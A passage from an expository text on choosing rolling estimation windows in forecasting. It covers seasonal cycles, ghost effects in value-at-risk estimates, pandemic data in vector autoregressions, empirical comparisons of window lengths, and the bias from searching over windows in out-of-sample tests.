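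$$D = \frac{\sin(15^\circ W)}{W \sin 15^\circ} ,$$

where a negative D means that the delayed wave is upside down. Subtracting this wave from the outcome and averaging the squared difference over a full cycle gives

$$\text{MSFE} = \tfrac12\Big[1 + D^2 - 2D\cos\big(15^\circ (W+1)\big)\Big] .$$

| Window length W | Delay in months | Height D | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
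| 6 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 8 | −0.18 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 9.5 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The problem with short windows is delay. At W = 6 the forecast is more than a quarter of a cycle behind, so it tends to be high when the outcome is low. That makes it much less accurate than a forecast that ignores the cycle.

At W = 9 the delay is even longer, but high and low months in the window mostly cancel. The forecast moves less far in the wrong direction, so the error falls slightly. At W = 12 the high and low months cancel completely, and the forecast is the average.

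At W = 15, the latest 12 months cancel and leave only the oldest three, which fall at the same point of the cycle as the latest three. The forecast is therefore exactly one fifth of the forecast from a three-month window, and it moves in the right direction again. Its MSFE is slightly lower than that of the three-month forecast, because its smaller swings reduce the error from the two-month delay. At W = 18, the forecast is one third of the six-month forecast, so it moves in the wrong direction again.

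Noise changes which window is best. If the series also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.5, estimation adds 0.5/W to the error. Excluding the noise in the outcome itself, the error is 0.63 at W = 1. The best window is 14 months, with an error of 0.45, but at 18 months the error rises to 0.61.

A forecaster who knows that a cycle is annual can avoid the problem by including the month as an input. Business cycles are harder to remove because they vary in length. This variation also makes the pattern less regular, since a window that cancels one cycle will not quite cancel the next.

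### Telling these causes from sampling noise

Measured accuracy also varies when the process does not change. If forecast errors are independent and normal, the MSFE over P forecasts has a standard error of √(2/P) times the error variance. With 50 forecasts, this is 0.2 times the variance, so chance alone could plausibly move the MSFE from 0.8 times the variance in one stretch to 1.3 times in the next.

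When a process is stable, the errors of a rolling-mean forecast have only a faint pattern over time. It arises because the outcome behind today's error leaves the window after W periods. Errors W periods apart have a correlation of −1/(W + 1), or about −0.05 when W is 20. A forecaster would need about 1,700 forecasts to detect a correlation that small.

A break leaves a run of errors with the same sign that shrink linearly to zero over W periods. The break shows up sooner in the signed errors than in the squared errors. With W = 60 and λ = 1, the first 20 errors after the break average 0.84, which is 3.8 standard errors from zero. Their MSFE exceeds the noise variance by 0.73, which is about 2.3 standard errors.

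An outlier produces one huge error followed by a run of small errors in the opposite direction, which stops abruptly after W periods, when the outlier leaves the window. Re-running the forecasts with another window length helps distinguish this effect from a real change in the process. If W rises from 20 to 25, the run should end five periods later, whereas the date of a real change would not move.

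With an annual cycle, errors 12 months apart resemble each other and errors six months apart have opposite signs. A regression whose window length W is close to its number of parameters occasionally produces an extreme forecast with no unusual outcome nearby. These patterns are easier to find in a long record than a short one, and a forecaster who searches many windows after the fact will find some by chance.

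### Ghost effects in bank risk estimates

The jumps are particularly abrupt when banks estimate value-at-risk (VaR) from past returns. In historical simulation, a bank applies each past day's market movements to its current portfolio, sorts the resulting gains and losses, and reads off the loss at the chosen rank. *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors* (Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, 2015) describes a typical large bank's model from the late 1990s, which used 1,000 days of data and took the 10th-worst loss as the 99% VaR, the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days.

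A mean moves a little with every new observation, but a ranked loss can stay the same for weeks and then jump. With 250 days of data, the estimate is the third-worst loss. If the portfolio doesn't change, this estimate rises only when a new loss joins the worst three and falls only when one of those three leaves the window. It can therefore fall even if markets have become no calmer.

Risk managers call these jumps ghost effects. In an example from AcadiFi, a question bank for finance exams, VaR falls by $3 million on day 251 because a large loss drops out of the 250-day window, although market conditions have not changed.

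Extreme losses may also have little effect when they arrive. In *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, Pritsker (2001) examined an S&P 500 portfolio around the crash of 19 October 1987, using a 250-day window. Estimated VaR was essentially unchanged the day after the crash. The crash had become the worst loss in the window, so the previous second-worst loss became the third-worst, and it happened to be almost equal to the loss it replaced.

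Pritsker compared this with a method that gives recent days exponentially larger weights. With a decay factor of 0.99, the latest day gets just over 1% of the weight, so the crash immediately became the 1% VaR. The crash's weight falls below 1% after nine trading days, though, and if no other large losses have occurred by then, the estimate still drops suddenly to the next-worst loss. With a decay factor of 0.97, the drop comes after 37 days.

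Both methods also ignore gains. A portfolio that bet against the market made a huge profit on the day of the crash, but its estimated risk did not rise until the market partly recovered over the next two days and the portfolio lost money.

The true VaR of real returns is unknown, so Pritsker also simulated 200 years of daily data for each of several exchange rates. The simulations used a GARCH model fitted to returns from 1973 to 1997. In this model, large movements in either direction raise the next day's volatility. When volatility starts at its long-run average, true risk rises on about 32% of days. A correct historical-simulation estimate rises on only about 1% of days, because only a loss beyond the current VaR can raise it.

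Errors in historical-simulation VaR estimates build up over time. Averaged across currencies, the typical error was about 25% of true VaR. In one two-year stretch of simulated data for the British pound, true VaR exceeded the estimate by between 40% and 100% for about 50 trading days. The correlation between errors was about 0.95 when they were one day apart and about 0.5 when they were 50 days apart.

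Banks can't observe these errors directly, and their usual check can barely reveal them even when they are large and persistent. Banks check a VaR model by counting the days on which losses exceed it, and the methods looked good by this measure, with losses exceeding the 1% VaR on 1.5% of days. If a model adjusts slowly, those days should cluster, but their correlations over time were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 for historical simulation. Pritsker calculates that if the first six correlations were all 0.015, as they were for the weighted method with a decay factor of 0.97, a standard test would need 37 years of daily data to detect the problem.

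The simulations use normal returns, which favors methods that assume them, such as estimating volatility with exponentially declining weights. That method responds to gains as well as losses, and in all but one case it failed less than 10% of the time to register an increase in risk. Pritsker notes that extreme returns are more common in real markets, where assuming normality causes serious errors. Historical simulation would respond slowly even if the simulated returns were not normal, because its slowness comes from the ranking.

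A shorter window is only a partial remedy. According to Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, it responds faster but estimates extreme losses less accurately, and no historical-simulation estimate can exceed the worst loss in its window. Some banks used the higher of two estimates, one from 100 days and one from 2,500. Li and colleagues let the window length adapt to the data, and found that fixed windows reacted later than adaptive ones to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

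Jumps in VaR can cost money straight away, because clearing houses use VaR models to decide how much collateral traders must post and often require payment by the next morning.

### The spring of 2020 in the estimation sample

The pandemic produced extreme observations in almost every macroeconomic series at once. US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by 10 points in April. Forecasters had to decide whether to include these months when estimating their models.

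Two research teams studied this with vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from the past values of all of them. Both teams used samples that start at a fixed date, but the same question arises with a rolling window that contains 2020. An extreme month does more harm in an autoregression than in a mean because it enters first as an outcome and then as an input to later months. As an input, its size gives it great influence on the coefficients.

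Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. They let the standard deviation of the shocks change in March, April and May 2020, and estimated it at about 17, 70 and 20 times its normal level. Dividing each month's data by its factor before least-squares estimation reduces the influence of these extreme months, so that April 2020 gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month.

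When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months like any others, those 3 months out of 378 were enough to make the model's estimated responses to a rise in unemployment explosive. Dropping them gave much the same responses as the rescaled model, so they consider dropping acceptable for estimating coefficients. They object to it for forecasting, because a model estimated without the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

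Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, report on forecasts they published every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using an existing model of 11 US series with data starting in 1964. They left the model unchanged but estimated its coefficients only on data through January 2020. Each forecast still started from the latest data, including data from the pandemic.

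At the end of April 2020, it made little difference whether the model was estimated on the full sample or only on data through January. A month later, April's figures were available, and adding that one month to a sample of more than 650 doubled the predicted fall in GDP. The median forecast from the full sample put GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40% below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20% below when the estimation sample ended in January.

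Both forecasts were far too pessimistic, since GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level during 2021. Excluding the extreme months kept the coefficients stable, but it gave the model no information that this recession would be unusually short. The median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters was much more accurate in the second quarter of 2020. From July the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's.

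By January 2021, the full sample, the January 2020 cut-off and a sample without March to June 2020 produced similar median forecasts. The forecasts differed mainly in their uncertainty, which was greatest with the full sample. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping the four months and keeping everything after them. They also tried Lenza and Primiceri's rescaling and found its forecast ranges unreasonably wide, because the estimated volatility faded too slowly.

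The two teams' disagreement about uncertainty is unresolved. Lenza and Primiceri had no data after May 2020, so their assumption that volatility would decline by about 20% a month was a guess. Schorfheide and Song had 17 months of forecasts, too few for summary statistics, so they judged them from plots. Their narrower ranges missed at least once, when unemployment fell faster than the 90% range in the July 2020 forecast allowed. In the application in *Pandemic Priors*, a paper on the same problem, the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

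With a rolling window, a forecaster can make this decision by accident when choosing W. At the end of 2024, a 56-month window started in May 2020 and excluded April's ten-point rise in unemployment, while a 57-month window included it. If the forecast was the average monthly change in unemployment over the window, including April raised it by nearly 0.2 points, about twice the size of a typical monthly change. A ten-year window will include April 2020 until the spring of 2030. Dropping that month will then lower the average monthly change by about 0.08 points, regardless of what unemployment is doing at the time.

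## What forecasting records show about short, long and expanding windows

To test whether discarding old data improves forecasts, researchers re-run past forecasts of real series with several windows and compare the errors on the same dates. Many report the rolling window's root MSFE (the square root of its MSFE) divided by the expanding window's. A ratio below 1 means that the rolling window was more accurate, and a ratio of 0.95 means that its MSFE was about 10% lower.

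### Two hundred British and American series

In *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010) tested estimation windows on 94 UK series from 1977 to 2008 and 97 US series from 1960 to 2008. The quarterly series include output, prices, wages, employment and money. The model predicts each series one quarter ahead from its latest value, so it has only two coefficients. The researchers estimated it on rolling windows of 40 and 60 quarters. They also tried exponential weights and an average of the forecasts from all possible windows. They used an expanding window as the benchmark.

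A test found structural breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones. The test used the whole sample, so a forecaster could not have run it at the time. The table shows the root MSFE relative to the expanding window's, averaged over the series.

| Test period | Rolling, W = 40 | Rolling, W = 60 | Average of all windows | Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
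| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.925 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.033 | 1.012 | 1.032 | 1.043 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.999 | 1.040 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.002 | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.984 |

In the UK, both rolling windows beat the expanding one in both periods, and the shorter window did better. In the US, the gains were small or absent, and the ranking of the two rolling windows reversed from one period to the next.

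When the first test period began in each country, only about 60 quarters of data existed, so the 60-quarter window initially covered the whole sample, just as the expanding window did. The two windows began to differ only as new data arrived.

A few series heavily influence the averages. For one UK measure of the money stock in the 1990s, the 40-quarter window's root MSFE was 0.118 times the benchmark's, while the 60-quarter window's was 0.949 times. Such a large gap suggests that the shorter window had dropped a few extreme old observations that the longer one still included. Without this series, the average ratio for the 40-quarter window would rise from 0.957 to 0.966. The median ratio, which is less sensitive to extremes, was 0.974.

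A break in a series did not guarantee that a rolling window would reduce the forecast error either. The test detected a break in UK spending on durable goods, yet in the 1990s the 40-quarter window's error was 53% larger than the benchmark's. It detected no break in consumer prices, where the same window reduced the error by 18%.

In the same study, the researchers simulated series with a single shift in the mean at observation 110 and scored the forecasts from observation 100 to 150. The next table shows how the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations of the noise, affects the root MSFE relative to the expanding window.

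| Shift in the mean | Rolling, W = 20 | Rolling, W = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2.8 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

A shift must exceed 0.4 standard deviations for the short window's benefit to outweigh its extra noise. Changes in persistence had to be large to matter. When the coefficient on the latest value rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the 20-observation window tied with the expanding one, and the 60-observation window reduced the error by 2%.

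### Random breaks in theory and in the data

Eklund and colleagues also worked out how the methods should rank if breaks arrive at random. In their main model, the mean has a fixed probability of jumping in each period, as in the earlier example of a mean that moves unevenly. With T observations and a drift rate of δ, the part of the excess MSFE that comes from out-of-date observations is approximately

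$$\frac{\delta^2 T}{3} \;\text{(expanding)}, \qquad \frac{7\,\delta^2 T}{54} \;\text{(average of all windows)}, \qquad \frac{\delta^2 W}{3} \;\text{(rolling)}.$$

Averaging over all windows therefore removes 61% of this error, but the error still grows with the sample size. With exponential weighting, it stays bounded however long the sample becomes. The study's ranking is therefore exponential weights first, rolling windows second, window averaging third and the expanding window last.

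The ranking depends on the rolling window being a very small fraction of the sample. Setting the second and third expressions equal shows that a rolling window beats the average of all windows only if W is below 7T/18, or 39% of the sample. Exponential weights rank ahead of rolling windows because W grows without limit in the theory. That lead has little bearing on practice, since a window fixed at 40 quarters also has a bounded error.

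In the UK data, averaging beat the 40-quarter window. This agrees with the ranking, because in the 1990s that window held between 44% and 67% of the available data. In the US after 1986, the window held less than 39% and averaging still did better, which contradicts the ranking. This isn't surprising, because the formulas leave out estimation noise, which matters more when breaks are rare. For a plain mean, averaging over all windows is about as noisy as using a single window of half the sample, and half of the US sample was well over 40 quarters by then.

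The accuracy of exponential weights depended on how fast they declined. With γ = 0.95, the weighted data have the same average age as the data in a 39-quarter window, and the forecasts beat those from the 40-quarter window in four of the five periods. The researchers also averaged three forecasts with γ equal to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which correspond to windows of about 19, 9 and 6 quarters. This combination had the highest average error of all the methods in every period, between 3% and 31% above the expanding window's.

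The theoretical ranking reverses if each break draws a new mean around a fixed long-run average, instead of starting from the previous mean, because old levels then help predict future ones. Exponential weights come last, and the other three methods tie in large samples. In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, a later version of the study, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) conclude that no method is uniformly superior.

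### Rolling windows in larger models

Clark and McCracken (2007) write in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* that fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares, which applies exponential weights to a regression, "consistently rank among the worst" methods.

They forecast US output, inflation and short-term interest rates from 1970 to 2005. For output and its price index, they used only the figures published by each forecast date, whereas Eklund and colleagues ignored later revisions. The models were vector autoregressions with three variables, four lags of each and a constant, so every equation had 13 coefficients. They compared 86 methods, 20 of which used a rolling window. The window was always 60 quarters long, so the study does not show how a longer or shorter one would have performed.

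In the detailed rankings, rolling windows did less badly than the verdict implies. The rolling version of each model in the main comparisons was less accurate on average than the expanding version. But one rolling model with two lags had an average rank of 41.2 among the 86 methods, compared with 32.8 for its expanding version, so both were in the middle of the field. Discounted least squares did worse, as did models that adjusted each forecast by the average of the last four errors. Averages across models did best, and Clark and McCracken (2007) found in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* that simple averages worked particularly well.

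The study reports forecasts of GDP growth and inflation in the GDP price index from five models, each estimated with both rolling and expanding windows. With two variables, two periods and three horizons for each model, there are 60 comparisons, and the expanding window was more accurate in 49. For three of the models, the next table gives the rolling window's root MSFE divided by the expanding window's. The second model uses changes in inflation and interest rates instead of their levels. The third uses Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards preset values, much as a ridge penalty does.

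| Forecast and model | 1970–84, one quarter | 1970–84, one year | 1985–2005, one quarter | 1985–2005, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, basic | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| GDP growth, changes | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| GDP growth, shrinkage | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Inflation, basic | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.47 |
| Inflation, changes | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Inflation, shrinkage | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.28 |

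The rolling window's clearest improvement was for GDP growth after 1984 in the model that uses changes, where it reduced the error by 12%. But the forecasts with and without the rolling window were both poor, and less accurate than an autoregression that used only two past values of GDP growth.

The largest loss was in one-year inflation forecasts after 1984, where the rolling window raised the basic model's error by 47%. The years in the window may partly explain this. At the start of 1985, a 60-quarter window covered 1970 to 1984, when US inflation was unusually high and volatile. The expanding sample also included the calmer years before 1970, which were more like the years being forecast. If so, this is a real example of the pattern described earlier, in which a window that contains a whole crisis does worse than a much longer one.

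A later test fits this explanation. Clark and McCracken evaluated forecasts of core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, for 1996 to 2005. By then the rolling window no longer included data from the 1970s. Rolling models were among the few that beat the simple benchmark in forecasting the current quarter, although not by a statistically significant margin.

That benchmark forecast the change in inflation from the latest forecast error, using a coefficient estimated on a short window of the last 40 quarters. It outperformed most of the vector autoregressions, including those estimated on all the data. The study does not report a version of the benchmark with an expanding window, so the result shows that a small model can do well with 40 observations, but not that it did better with 40 than it would have with more.

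The same contrast appears with exponential weights. A factor of γ = 0.95 per quarter worked well for the two-coefficient model in the UK. Clark and McCracken used the same factor in inflation equations with up to 13 coefficients, where it raised the basic model's one-quarter forecast error by 10% in 1970–1984 and by 17% in 1985–2005, compared with ordinary least squares on all the data.

### Inflation forecasts from five to thirty years of data

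Most of these studies try only one or two window lengths, too few to show where accuracy stops improving. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, tried five lengths, from 60 to 360 months, and an expanding window. They forecast the annual rate of US consumer price inflation every month from 1988 to 2017, so every window was tested on the same outcomes.

They were interested in long memory, where the effect of a shock fades very slowly. They compared an autoregression, with the number of lags chosen from the data, with several long-memory models. The simplest of these used a rate of fading that was fixed in advance rather than estimated. The table shows the MSFE of the autoregression and this simplest model one and six months ahead, and of a plain average of past inflation one month ahead.

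| Window in months | Autoregression, one month | Long memory, one month | Plain average, one month | Autoregression, six months | Long memory, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.154 | 0.134 | 4.39 | 3.17 | 1.80 |
| 120 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 5.57 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| 180 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 6.82 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 240 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 8.25 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| 360 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 9.44 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
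| Expanding | 0.106 | 0.105 | 8.08 | 1.67 | 1.62 |

Lengthening the window from 60 to 120 months reduced the autoregression's MSFE by 30% one month ahead and by 43% six months ahead. Lengthening it beyond 120 months hardly changed the one-month results. Hassler and Pohle recommend a window of 120 to 240 months, which they say balances estimation noise against gradual structural change.

The evidence against short windows is much stronger than the evidence against long ones. With an expanding window, the autoregression's MSFE was only 3% above its best result at the one-month horizon and 5% above it at the six-month horizon. At six months, the autoregression did better with a 360-month window than with a 120-month one, so the lower end of the recommended range suits it poorly. The researchers report very similar results for monthly changes in US prices and for German inflation, but do not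 print them.

Fixing the rate at which the influence of past data fades made the long-memory model less sensitive to window length. For forecasts six months ahead, shrinking the window from 240 to 60 months doubled the autoregression's MSFE but raised the long-memory model's by only 17%. Exponential smoothing was even less sensitive, as expected, because it already discounts distant data. Its MSFE for forecasts one month ahead varied by only 8% across all the windows.

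The plain average did best with the shortest window, but even then its MSFE was more than 40 times that of the best autoregression. A plain average can follow inflation only by dropping old values, whereas an autoregression starts from the latest rate.

The plain average also did worse with the 360-month window than with the expanding window, which may be another effect of the 1970s. For much of the test, the 360-month window included the high inflation of that decade but not the low inflation before it, while the expanding window included both.

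### Daily volatility

Financial series offer far more observations. Hassler and Pohle repeated the experiment on the logarithm of the S&P 500's daily volatility from 2000 to 2018, calculated from five-minute price movements. They used windows of 125 to 1,000 trading days and an expanding window that started at 1,000 days.

One day ahead, the autoregression's MSFE was 0.098 with 125 days, 0.094 with 250 and 0.092 with the expanding window. The long-memory model with the fixed rate had an MSFE of 0.092 with 250 days and the same with longer windows. Five days ahead, the autoregression again did best with the expanding window, which was 8% better than the 125-day window. Volatility changed greatly over these years, which included the financial crisis, but discarding old data did not clearly help these models.

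The plain average was again most accurate with the shortest window. Its MSFE was 0.197 with 125 days and 0.369 with the expanding window, both at least twice the autoregression's. On the same series, these results support dropping old data when forecasting with the average but keeping all of it when forecasting with the autoregression.

These results do not carry over to stock returns. Past volatility predicts future volatility well, whereas the direction of the market is very hard to predict. With a signal that weak, least squares can need many decades of stable data to beat a forecast of zero, so a window can be far too short to be useful even when all its data are still relevant. Recent data can still help, as Capponi and colleagues found for industry returns.

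### Separating estimation noise from the benefit of newer data

The quarterly studies differ in the number of coefficients, the length of the record and the number of breaks. The formula for estimation noise, p/(W − p − 1), helps separate these effects. Applying it to the rolling window and to the average size of the expanding sample gives an estimate of how much the rolling window should raise the root MSFE if nothing changed over time. If the actual increase is smaller, dropping old data helped. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes independent predictors, while these models use past values as predictors.

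| One-quarter forecasts | Coefficients | Window length W | Expected from noise alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK series, 1992–1999 | 2 | 40 | +1% | −4% |
| UK series, 2000–2008 | 2 | 40 | +2% | −8% |
| US series, 1975–1986 | 2 | 40 | +1% | +3% |
| US series, 1986–1997 | 2 | 40 | +2% | 0% |
| US series, 1998–2008 | 2 | 40 | +2% | 0% |
| US GDP growth, 1970–1984 | 13 | 60 | +4% | +15% |
| US GDP growth, 1985–2005 | 13 | 60 | +8% | +3% |
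| US inflation, 1970–1984 | 13 | 60 | +4% | −1% |
| US inflation, 1985–2005 | 13 | 60 | +8% | +15% |

In six of the nine rows, the rolling window did better than noise alone would imply, so relying on newer data usually had some benefit. A model with two coefficients needs only a small benefit to forecast better with a rolling window, because its noise penalty is 1% or 2%. For US GDP growth after 1984, the benefit of dropping old data seems to have been about five percentage points. That would have clearly exceeded the small model's penalty, but it was less than the large model's penalty of 8%.

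All three exceptions come from US data, and two of them each cover a single series in a single period. Old data may have been especially useful in those cases, or the results may be partly chance. The vector autoregressions also use the same few decades of US history as the smaller models, so they are not independent evidence about how often the economy changes.

The most consistent finding is that forecasts can suffer when the window is short for the model. This appears in the results for vector autoregressions, monthly inflation and daily volatility, and in the steeply declining exponential weights that did badly in both countries. The evidence that a 40-quarter window improves forecasts comes mainly from the UK series, where breaks were common and the model was small. The evidence for a middle length comes from inflation, and even there the loss of accuracy from using all the data was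 at most 5% for the autoregression and the simplest long-memory model.

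## Why it is hard to test whether a window length works

One way to compare two window lengths is to re-run past forecasts with each and see which has the lower MSFE. But in a record of fixed length, a longer window leaves fewer forecasts to score. With 360 months of data, a 60-month window leaves 300 one-month-ahead forecasts, and a 240-month window leaves 120. If scoring starts as soon as the first window is full, changing W also changes the test period.

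This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shop owner compares windows of three and six weeks on her eight weeks of sales.

| Window | Weeks it can forecast | MSFE over those weeks | MSFE over weeks 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 4 to 8 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 weeks | 7 and 8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The three-week window is much more accurate than the six-week window in weeks 7 and 8, which both can forecast. It looks worse when each window is scored over all the weeks it can forecast. Most of its error comes from weeks 4 to 6, just after the rival shop closed, and the six-week window has no forecasts for those weeks.

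Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, point out that the window length and the date of the first estimation window are in principle separate choices, although researchers usually tie them together. A forecaster can separate them by scoring every window from the date when the longest one is full, but this shortens the test. In the 360-month record, the 60-month window would lose 180 of its 300 forecasts.

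The remaining forecasts may be too few to show which window is more accurate. If the mean is constant, a 60-period window's squared error is lower than a 10-period window's by an average of 0.083 times the noise variance. But the standard deviation of this gap across forecasts is about 0.6 times the noise variance, so it takes at least 200 forecasts for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

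### Trying many windows and reporting the best

Most research on this problem concerns a related test, in which two models use the same window and the researcher wants to know whether one forecasts better. Let $d_t$ be the first model's squared error at date t minus the second's. With P forecasts, the usual statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt P\;\bar d}{\hat\sigma} ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_t$ and $\hat\sigma$ estimates their standard deviation, allowing for correlation over time. The 5% threshold is ±1.96, so if the models are equally accurate, the test should find a difference only 5% of the time.

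Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, identify two ways the choice of window undermines out-of-sample forecast tests. Researchers who try many windows and report the best result will find predictability too often, while those who pick a single window arbitrarily may miss predictability that exists.

If a researcher tested five windows at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 141 windows, it would be 99.9%.

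Tests of different window lengths are not independent, because they share most of their forecast dates. If the models' estimation errors are small enough that every window gives nearly the same $d_t$ on a shared date, the test statistics for two windows have a correlation of $\sqrt{P_1/P_2}$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the numbers of forecasts left by the longer and shorter windows. In a sample of 200 observations, windows of 80 and 120 leave 120 and 80 forecasts, so the correlation is 0.82. For windows of 80 and 81 it is 0.996, so trying the second window adds almost nothing.

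Rossi and Inoue simulated this search with 200 observations and three kinds of test. Trying five windows from 20 to 160 produced false findings in 13% to 15% of samples. When they tried all 141 windows from 30 to 170, the rate was 18% to 25%, about what four to six independent tests would produce. The problem persists with more data. In very large samples, the rate for a comparison of two separate models was 26%.

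Scoring every window on the same dates stops a researcher from searching over test periods, but the researcher can still search over forecasts because each window produces different ones.

### Settling on one window

Research on exchange rates shows how arbitrary the choice of a single window length can be. Among the studies that Rossi and Inoue list, Meese and Rogoff (1983) used a window of 93 months, Clark and West used 120, as did Molodtsova and Papell, and Qi and Wu used 216. With quarterly data, Cheung and colleagues used windows of 42 and 59 quarters, Chinn used 45, and Gourinchas and Rey used 104 (26 years).

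Rossi and Inoue simulated a predictor that works only in the first part of a 200-observation sample, to measure what a test using one window can miss. They compared a model that includes the predictor with one that leaves it out. The table shows how often they detected the predictor at the 5% level, using either a single-window test or one of two tests that combine all the windows from 30 to 170 observations.

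| Predictor works until observation | W = 20 | W = 80 | W = 160 | Sup test | Average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never works | 6.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 44.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| 80 | 92.5% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 93.5% | 64.7% |
| 120 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

In simulations where the predictor works only until observation 80, tests with a 20-observation window almost always detect its predictive power, while tests with an 80-observation window usually do not. Much of this difference comes from the test period. With the 80-observation window, the first forecast is for observation 81, when the predictor has already stopped working. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how the choice of test period affects the result than of how much data to use for estimation.

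### The sup and average tests

Rossi and Inoue treat the window as a "nuisance parameter", something that affects the test but is not what the researcher wants to learn about. They do not look for the best window, as cross-validation does. Their procedure for comparing two models has four steps:

1. Fix the range of windows in advance. They recommend every length from 15% to 85% of the sample.
2. Make both models' forecasts with each window and calculate the test statistic.
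3. For the sup test, take the largest absolute value of the statistic. For the average test, take the mean of the absolute values.
4. Compare the result with a critical value that allows for the search. At the 5% level, it is 2.75 for the sup test and 1.74 for the average test, instead of the usual 1.96.

Rossi and Inoue found the critical values by simulation. If two models are equally accurate, the running total of the $d_t$ behaves like a random walk, and the total starts at a different date for each window length. They generated 50,000 random walks, applied step 3 to each, and found the value that only 5% of the results exceeded.

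The sup test uses the strongest result from any window, with a threshold that accounts for having searched across windows. It suits predictability that appears at only some window lengths. The average test requires a result that holds across the range of windows. Neither test always gives the best chance of detection. In a comparison of two separate models, where one was better until observation 120, a test with a window of 20 detected the difference in 69% of samples and one with a window of 80 in 12%, compared with 30% for the sup test and 5% for the average test.

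When one model contains the other, as in the table above, the procedure uses a different statistic from Clark and McCracken:

$$\frac{\sum_t e_{1,t}\,(\hat y_{2,t} - \hat y_{1,t})}{\frac1P\sum_t e_{2,t}^2} .$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the smaller and larger models. The numerator is positive if the larger model tends to move the forecast in the direction that would correct the smaller model's error. Only large positive values count as evidence for the larger model, so the test takes the sign into account and uses its own thresholds.

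Rossi and Inoue applied this version to monthly exchange rates from March 1973 to January 2008. They compared two economic models with a random walk, which forecasts no change. The first model used the gap between two countries' short-term interest rates. The second used differences in inflation and output, following the Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates. The table shows the number of currencies for which each model beat the random walk at the 5% level.

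| Model | Currencies tested | W = 120 alone | Sup test | Average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Taylor rule | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictability is much stronger when the search covers more windows. The sup test supports this conclusion, since it detects predictability in 13 of 17 cases, where chance alone would produce about one. But the average test detects it in only four. For Sweden, the interest-rate model's statistic was 57.8 at its best window, −22.3 at 120 months and −2.4 on average. Someone forecasting the Swedish krona would have needed to know the good window beforehand, and the sup test does not identify it in advance.

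Rossi and Inoue tended to find exchange-rate predictability at shorter windows, which they attribute to instability in the relationships. This is plausible, but in their procedure a shorter window generally also brings earlier forecasts into the test, so the results may partly reflect exchange rates that were easier to predict in earlier years.

### Choosing where the test begins

An expanding window has no fixed length, but the researcher still has to decide how much data to set aside before the first forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied this choice independently of Rossi and Inoue and found a similar problem. They compared a benchmark with a model that adds useless predictors, and searched every starting point for the forecasts from 10% to 90% of the way through the sample. A nominal 5% test then falsely indicated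 predictability 15% of the time with one extra predictor and almost 22% of the time with five.

False findings were most likely when the test started late. Searching only the starting points between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample raised the rate above 10%. This is partly because late test periods overlap less with each other. Moving the start from 10% to 20% of the sample drops a ninth of the forecasts, whereas moving it from 80% to 90% drops half of them, so the second test is much less like the first.

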